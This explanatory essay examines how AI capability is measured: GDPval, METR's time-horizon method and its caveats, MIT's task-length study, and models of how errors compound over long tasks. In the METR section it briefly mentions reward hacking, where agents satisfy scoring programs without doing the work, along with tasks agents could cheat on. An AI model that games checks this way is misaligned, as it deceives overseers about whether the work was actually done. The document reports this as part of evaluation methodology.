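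Finally, the tasks come fully specified, whereas the band's audio technician would normally have to ask the band who uses an earpiece. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the context. Models newer than this 2025 one may cope better, but the high scores of 2026 are for the fully specified version. GDPval therefore compares AI with people who are better than the median coworker, but on work that is better prepared than a coworker's would be, and there is no reason to expect these differences to cancel out.

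### Two workers with the same median

The size of the losses matters a great deal, as an example shows. Suppose a firm employs two bookkeepers, each of whom does 100 jobs. A normal job is worth $400 to the firm, close to the average value of a published GDPval task. The first bookkeeper does all 100 jobs to a normal standard, say 7 out of 10. The second does 97 to the same standard but makes a ruinous error in each of the other three, such as paying a forged invoice, costing the firm $20,000 each time.

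| | Steady bookkeeper | Erratic bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Median quality | 7 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Value of normal jobs | $40,000 | $38,800 |
| Cost of ruinous errors | $0 | $60,000 |
| Value to the firm | $40,000 | −$21,200 |

The median is the same because it depends only on the middle of the range. But the firm would be better off paying the second bookkeeper to stay at home if a ruinous error costs more than about $12,900.

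Blind comparisons would hardly show the difference. If graders pick at random between two normal jobs, the erratic bookkeeper wins half of the 97 normal jobs and none of the other three, for a win rate of 48.5% rather than 50%. With one comparison on each of 220 tasks, chance alone typically moves the result by more than three percentage points. If graders called equally good jobs a tie, the erratic bookkeeper would have a win-or-tie rate of 97%.

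Tirelessness makes this worse. A person who does one job a day for 240 days a year, and makes a ruinous error in 3% of them, makes about seven such errors a year. An AI with the same error rate that did ten jobs a day would make 72. The extra output is worth having only if the average job, including the disasters, has positive value.

### Strong at physics, weaker at paperwork

AI systems can fail at random, as an erratic bookkeeper does, but they also fail more often on some types of work than on others, and that pattern can look very strange next to a person's.

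For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 problems from current theoretical physics with unpublished answers. The problems are calculations that apply a known technique to a new case, the sort of thing a supervisor might give a starting graduate student. None is a famous open question. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. One requires adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took a physicist who had co-written the original paper about a day.

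GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right without hints, using web search and code, at an average cost of under $3. Without web search, it still solved 46. The one problem it failed with full access requires finding the equation behind a given curve, and no other agent solved it. Several of Astra's other answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists rechecked their own solutions and found that the mistakes were in those.

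Calling this a median coworker would be a serious understatement. The problems cover eleven areas, from fluid flow to particle physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. The median physicist would not know how to approach most of them, and no laboratory could hire one person who does all this.

Before calculating anything, a physicist has to choose a question worth asking and turn it into a problem that can be solved. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked for new problems get caught up in details that a physicist would find dull. They are also poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is just as interesting. The paper acknowledges that these are impressions rather than measurements.

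The same model scores much lower on office work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether an agent can carry out routine workflows in business software. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond but only 30.7% on GDP.pdf, a test from the data company Surge AI. Doctors, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals wrote that test's 100 tasks from their own work with documents. In one task, a claims handler reviews a claim for hail damage.

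Low scores like these should be read with care, because OpenAI's tables give no human score for either test, and a strict marking scheme can fail work that an employer would accept with a small correction. The professionals who wrote the GDP.pdf tasks do such work for a living, so their colleagues would plausibly score much higher than 30%, but this is a guess. The scores are also changing quickly. OpenAI's best score on AutomationBench rose from 18.1% to 41.4% between July and September 2026.

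Suppose a manager nonetheless wanted a single figure for Astra and averaged these five scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Unpublished physics calculations (TheoPhysEval) | 98% |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0% |
| Workflows in business software (AutomationBench) | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% |
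| Average | 75% |

Astra averages 75% across the five tests but doesn't score close to that on any of them. An employee with that average would probably be fairly good at everything, so her manager could give her most kinds of work and check it lightly. With Astra, the manager should hand over the physics but check the customer records closely. The average also depends on which tests are included. Without physics and mathematics, it drops to 59%.

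Lewis explains why the profile looks so odd. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single number such as IQ works tolerably for them, and AI models show the same tendency across benchmarks. But the two patterns match only loosely, so a model can score high on its own scale and still lack something that comes with ordinary human competence. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who marvels at human eyesight and is appalled by our sonar. By that reasoning, neither profile is the normal one. Employers, however, have designed jobs around human abilities, so the human profile is the relevant one for judging who can do the accountant's job.

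### Whether capability has units at all

Averaging test scores means assuming that ten points on one test are worth ten points on another, and that the step from 40% to 50% is as big as the step from 90% to 100%. Lewis argues that neither assumption holds, because nobody has a scale of AI capability with equal units. Temperature does have such a scale, since a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. But while someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, it would be silly to call her 50% better.

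He argues that a score is two steps removed from what people care about. A maths test score reflects skill at answering such questions, and that skill reflects mathematical ability. Scores can still put test-takers in the right order if these links are loose, but the gaps between scores are meaningful only if each link is almost exact, and for AI neither is. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent may be all that matters, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded.

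More elaborate measures don't escape the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks with the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. With α at 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and going from 50% to 88% as two. Those sizes come from the choice of curve. A nearly straight line fits the data about equally well and would give different ones.

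Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes of human work, but Lewis thinks they give absurd results if read as measures of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, that 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Much of the median-coworker claim still holds despite this argument, because finding a median requires only a ranking. A firm can find the median accountant at recording accruals by ranking accountants at that task, without measuring how far apart they are. A blind comparison also requires only a ranking. Lewis's objection becomes a problem when somebody combines performance on different tasks into one level of ability.

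Lewis acknowledges that one scale does have proper units. Each Elo rating corresponds to a number for the competitor's strength, and doubling that number doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. A supporter of GDPval could say that this is enough, since an employer mainly wants to know whose work is preferable. Lewis replies that frequent wins may reflect a small advantage. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an assessor who can detect differences of 1% will pick her nearly every time, while one who notices only large differences will often pick Bob. Their ratings would be far apart in the first case and close in the second, though neither worker has changed. Similarly, a model whose slides always look slightly neater could build up a large lead.

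Lewis doesn't rule out a better scale. Early thermometers disagreed with one another because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and physicists reached the current definition of temperature only after a long period of improving both theory and instruments. For now, he considers economic measures the least bad, since they have units that people care about. They are good enough for an employer. Nobody can say how much more capable the steady bookkeeper is than the erratic one, but the steady one is worth $61,200 more to the firm per hundred jobs.

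## Measuring how long a task an AI can complete

GDPval's headline score mixes short tasks with long ones, so it doesn't show at what length an agent starts to fail. The evaluation group METR arranges its tasks by length to find this out. Its measure, the time horizon, is the task length, in human working time, at which an AI is predicted to succeed 50% of the time (or at some other stated rate). Ngo's scale rates an AI by whether it can beat most experts who have a given amount of time. METR's measure is much easier to test, because the AI only has to finish a task that takes a person that long.

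### From timed humans to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from one minute to about 30 hours. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. A program scores all of them, so every task needs a result that software can check.

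METR paid skilled people to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years' relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7, because one slow person affects the geometric mean less. Where METR has no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.

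Next, an agent attempts the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first choose a scaffold using a small separate set of tasks. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set (eight in some earlier measurements), with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Afterwards they check for reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. They use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs and correct the scores.

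The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. METR (2026) gives the formula as

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. The fitting procedure chooses *h* and β to match the agent's successes and failures as well as possible, giving less weight to tasks that have many near-duplicates in the set. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate:

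*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, 1/*p* − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is a convenient example, though long out of date. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post citing METR's report on the model, gives its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives a β of about 0.8. The table shows the resulting curve's predictions for tasks of five lengths, with an example of each from METR's set.

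| Human time | Example | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Picking the shell script out of four file names | 99.8% |
| 1 minute | Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
| 9 minutes | Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation | 90% |
| 56 minutes | Writing a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 67% |
| 8 hours | Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster | 26% |

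The 80% horizon is more relevant to most employers than the 50% horizon, and in the 2025 paper it was typically about a fifth as long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Difficulty, not running time

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long a task takes a human, though people often read it as how long the AI can work before it breaks down. METR describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, and says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon might therefore need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. A long running time doesn't imply a long horizon either, since an agent might run all night and have a horizon of ten minutes.

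By METR's definition, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. A long task is harder to divide, such as debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault. For the accountant, entering 500 unrelated invoices is a short task repeated, while the month-end close is a long task because Thursday's entries depend on Monday's. Working without rest helps an AI with the invoices but doesn't by itself lengthen its horizon.

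METR measures human time using skilled contractors who have never seen the project before, so it suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that ratio held generally, GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes would correspond to about 8 to 27 minutes of work by an employee who knew the project.

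The contractors also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Some may have given up, so this isn't a clean measure of ability, but it makes a 50% success rate look less weak. The failures also affect the task lengths, because averaging only successful attempts leaves out people who were struggling and would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

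### A third always, a third never

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent has an even chance at each task, or that it always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

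This split limits what a manager can gain by running the agent again. Suppose each task in the mixed group succeeds half the time. A single attempt then works on 1/3 + 1/6, or half, of all the tasks. With three attempts, and somebody who can recognise a good result, the rate becomes

1/3 + 1/3 × 7/8 ≈ 63%

If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have completed 88% of them within three attempts. With the actual split, it can't complete more than about 67% however many attempts it gets, because one task in three is beyond its ability.

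The split is also evidence that GPT-5's abilities are uneven. All these tasks take people about the same time, yet some were easy for GPT-5 and others impossible, so human time only roughly predicts how hard a task is for an AI. A manager can't use the time horizon to identify which tasks fall in the reliable third, and a task from her own office may not resemble any in the set.

### Fifty minutes to a working week

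The best model in the March 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The longest horizon among available models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if that trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the test, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly to fix confusing instructions, faulty scoring and tasks on which agents could easily cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend became steeper,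 and the doubling time for models since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take it literally. In January she had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by early March she thought this much too low. But she also explained that the interval was so wide because the test had few very long tasks, most of the human times for those tasks were guesses, and the newest models could already do nearly everything in the test. In May,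 when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published a new edition with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, which is understandable because timing two people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, well over the total for the original paper.

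### How far to trust the figures

Estimates of long time horizons depend on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay prompted by the first result for Opus 4.5, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered at the time, so passing one or two more would noticeably raise a model's score. The tasks covered topics such as machine learning and cybersecurity, which AI companies train on for commercial reasons. A company could raise its models' measured horizons by collecting more training material on those topics, and the models might be no better at anything else.

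In March 2026, METR checked its assumptions and found some support for this worry. About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, but cuts it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on four problems, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate, which is still a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

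The choice of curve can also have strange effects. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which makes it cross the 50% line at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%.

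Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest therefore probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's correction for failed attempts would lengthen horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published ones are too long or too short.

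The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by more than 10%, although an error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models alike does not change the trend. For a similar reason, comparisons between models are more reliable than the wide intervals suggest. METR points out that the intervals show how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas two models in the same edition are tested on the same tasks.

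Even if the doubling time is correct, the doublings aren't necessarily equal steps. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that GPT-2 could do two-second tasks and GPT-5 three-hour ones, and so described GPT-5's tasks as 5,400 times "harder". Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This supports Lewis's doubts about treating minutes as units of capability. Some of the rapid growth around 2024 and early 2025, when horizons were in that 2-to-30-minute range, may also have required less improvement than the chart suggests.

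### Clean tasks and messy ones

A task that a program can score has to be cleaner than most office work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

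METR relies on this finding when it defends the trend. It also reports similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the growth rate is the same everywhere, a lower starting point only means a delay. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an employer whose tasks have horizons a tenth as long as METR's is a year behind the trend. The disagreement is about whether messy work improves as fast, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from companies' internal data that it doesn't.

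The scoring method also affects the result. An automated check runs a piece of software and examines the output, but a person who is going to use the software also cares whether a colleague could understand it and whether it will break something else. METR calls this broader judgement holistic scoring and says that agents' performance drops substantially under it. The same would presumably be true in accounting, where a program would pass a set of accounts whose totals all agree, even if an auditor would send it back because half the entries have no explanation.

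For the November edition, METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design a new test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

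The designs are improving. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", in METR's words, while those from Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", though still not good enough to use. There are too few such tasks to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects that establishing one will remain difficult. A likely reason for the lag is that companies have improved coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This works best when a computer can quickly check which attempts succeeded, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good one.

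These results are hard to apply to the median-coworker claim, because most employees couldn't design a useful evaluation for METR either. But many ordinary jobs involve a simpler version of the same problem, in which nobody can say exactly what a good result is until they see it. The accountant has to decide how much explanation the bank will want for a bad quarter, and no scoring program could check whether she got it right.

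### A much flatter curve in ordinary office work

METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group examined how AI's success varies with task length across most of the economy. They wanted to know how AI would arrive in people's jobs. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, each improvement in AI makes a narrow band of tasks suddenly feasible, like a wave breaking over them. If it falls gently, each improvement raises performance a little on almost every task, like a tide.

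The researchers started from O*NET's task statements and kept those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote about 12,000 specific examples covering 6,648 of these tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with experience of the work said how long each example would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

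Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. This is unusually close to a direct test of the median-coworker claim, since the scale refers to an average worker rather than an expert. On this scale, the models matched or beat the average worker about half the time, and the sample includes many small and old models. But the raters relied on their own idea of what an average colleague would write, with no human answer for comparison.

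Success fell only slightly with task length. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by 0.27, where log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the drop was 1.08. If AI succeeds at a task 60% of the time, it would succeed at one ten times as long about 53% of the time with the MIT slope and 34% with METR's.

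The time horizon stops being useful when the slope is as flat as MIT's. The 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with about five times shorter in METR's first results. Tiny improvements would also produce enormous jumps in the horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's current figure. Yet over the same period, from spring 2024 to autumn 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to 70%. For this reason, the researchers prefer success rates to horizons as a measure of progress.

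Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. METR's set includes tasks that take seconds, which might make its curve steeper, but leaving out the shortest ones only changed the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Raters may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. They think differences between the tasks are a more likely explanation, since METR's mostly have definite answers and theirs are open-ended.

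The subject of the work can't explain much of it. For computer and mathematical occupations, the closest match to METR's tasks, the MIT slope was 0.29, hardly steeper than the overall figure. The slope was 0.18 for business and financial work, which includes accounting, and 0.14 for office administration. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any group, at 49.8%, but that rate showed no clear relationship with task length.

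The format of the test probably matters more. The models got all the information they needed in the request and wrote a single answer of no more than 700 words, without opening files, using software or asking anyone a question. Mertens and colleagues note that the word limit should, if anything, have hurt the models on long tasks and so made the curve steeper. That is true if raters marked answers down for being incomplete. But a rater who sees a tidy 600-word answer to a task that would take her a week can't easily tell whether the work behind it is sound, and may assume it is. METR avoids this leniency by scoring with programs, and its agents have to complete every step of the task, with a chance of going wrong at each one.

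## How errors build up over a long task

A small chance of a mistake at each step becomes a large chance over a long task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the agent succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

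By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. At accuracy *p* per step, an agent can complete ln *s*/ln *p* steps with a success rate of *s*. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The same improvement would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a benchmark of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is.

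Most work allows some repair. An accountant who pays a bill twice will find the mistake when the bank statement doesn't match her records. If an agent makes errors on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time.

| Steps | 99% right per step, no repair | Same agent, 90% of errors fixed |
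|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With repair, the agent can handle tasks ten times longer here, but its success rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, because one error in ten is permanent. Suppose instead that every error can be fixed. If the agent goes off track with probability *e* at each step and, once off track, gets back on with probability *r*, its chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*e* + *r*) over a long run. With a 1% chance of going wrong and a 10% chance of recovering, that comes to 91%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million.

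Whether errors build up depends on the work as much as on the agent. An accountant can reverse a wrong ledger entry weeks later, but she may never recover a payment on a forged invoice. She also needs something to check her work against to find the errors. A bank statement shows a double payment, but there is nothing to check an estimate of an unbilled cost against until the bill arrives.

### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

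Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the formula that assumes no errors are repaired to argue that today's language models are a dead end. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. LeCun argued that every token has some chance *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. His slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

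The algebra is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and errors are permanent. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. But even without the first two assumptions, the success rate still shrinks exponentially as answers get longer if every token carries at least some minimum risk of error and errors are permanent.

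The assumption that errors are permanent fails because models can correct them. A language model can't delete a token, but it can write that its last line was wrong and try again. An agent can run its code, read the error message and change the code. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs by an early GPT-4 and a newer model. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that the newer model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed.

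The length of current tasks also suggests that not every error is permanent. If an agent made one permanent error per thousand tokens on average, half of its answers would be wrong after about 700 tokens, or roughly a page. To have a 50% chance of completing a 100,000-token task, it could make only about seven permanent errors per million tokens. That would be extremely hard to achieve if every error were permanent, but much easier if the agent corrected most of its errors.

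Miranda suggests testing this directly by checking whether success rates at different lengths follow LeCun's formula or the model in which an agent can recover from errors, but the post reports no results. LeCun's argument keeps some force for work that nobody can check, since an unnoticed error is permanent in practice. In the podcast, he also accepted that language models can reason in a simple way by producing many candidate answers and selecting the best, but he objected that this wastes computing power. That objection is about efficiency, and it assumes that the best answer can be identified.

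### A half-life for AI agents

Step counts are hard to apply to real work because there is no natural unit for a step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses minutes of human working time instead. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work if none has occurred so far. Under this assumption, an agent an hour into a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started.

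Call the hazard rate λ per minute, and divide a task of *t* minutes into *m* equal pieces. The agent gets through each piece with a probability of about 1 − λ*t*/*m*, and through all of them with probability (1 − λ*t*/*m*)^*m*. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

The 50% time horizon, *T*, is the length at which *S* equals one half. That gives *T* = ln 2/λ, and the curve becomes

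*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

*T* is therefore a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and each additional *T* of task length halves the success rate. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right, it has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right.

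The horizon at any other success rate *q* is *T* × ln *q*/ln 0.5, where *T* is the half-life. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine in the success rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents. Without running a formal test, he judged that it fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others, though it has one adjustable number and the logistic curve has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a half-life of 59 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15.

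The curve didn't fit the results for METR's human contractors, who succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. That would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better than AI at recovering from earlier mistakes. His other explanation was that the human data mix strong and weak contractors.

If the model is right, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, using METR's original doubling time of seven months. With the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the delay would be 22 months.

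### Does the hazard fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis by another researcher, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

The new parameter, *k*, determines how the hazard changes with task length. When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as before. The hazard falls with length if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1, as it does for a machine that wears out. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout, but nearly the same *k* as older ones.

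| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the 50% horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Eight times the 50% horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower *k* means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The 22% for people also matches the 12-hour result that the constant-hazard model couldn't explain.

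METR's data compare tasks of different lengths rather than following agents through each one, so they don't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The overall success rate drops by 29% over the first hour of length, but only by 9% between seven and eight hours. By seven hours nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the hazard appears to fall even though it is constant on every task.

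Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that better data of the same kind can't show whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A typical METR curve is compatible with all three, depending on how much the tasks differ from one another.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. In the example above, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 55%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao shows that this match holds for any mix of tasks with constant hazards, as long as the mix is the same at every length and the attempts are independent. If the hazard falls during a task, the chance of two successes equals the chance of one success at a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, the equivalent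 task is less than twice as long.

GPT-5 is a rough illustration. On METR's tasks near its 50% horizon, it always succeeded at about a third and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, two attempts both succeed on 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 42%, of all these tasks. With a constant hazard, its success rate would therefore fall to about 42% on tasks twice as long. METR's curve for GPT-5 reaches 42% at tasks only about one and a half times as long, which points to a rising hazard.

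Zhao ran this test properly on METR's published data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the first edition of the data, comparing attempts from different batches suggested a rising hazard. Results from the next edition were less clear. Three of the five strong models that allowed the same comparison showed a rise, but none of ten models did when the analysis covered only tasks with measured human times. Another analysis from 2026, which Zhao cites, found that requiring four successes out of four made the 50% horizon about 2.3 times shorter, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

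A rising hazard could mean that mistakes pile up during a task, or that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an AI. To tell these apart, researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

### What GPT-5 can do 99 times out of 100

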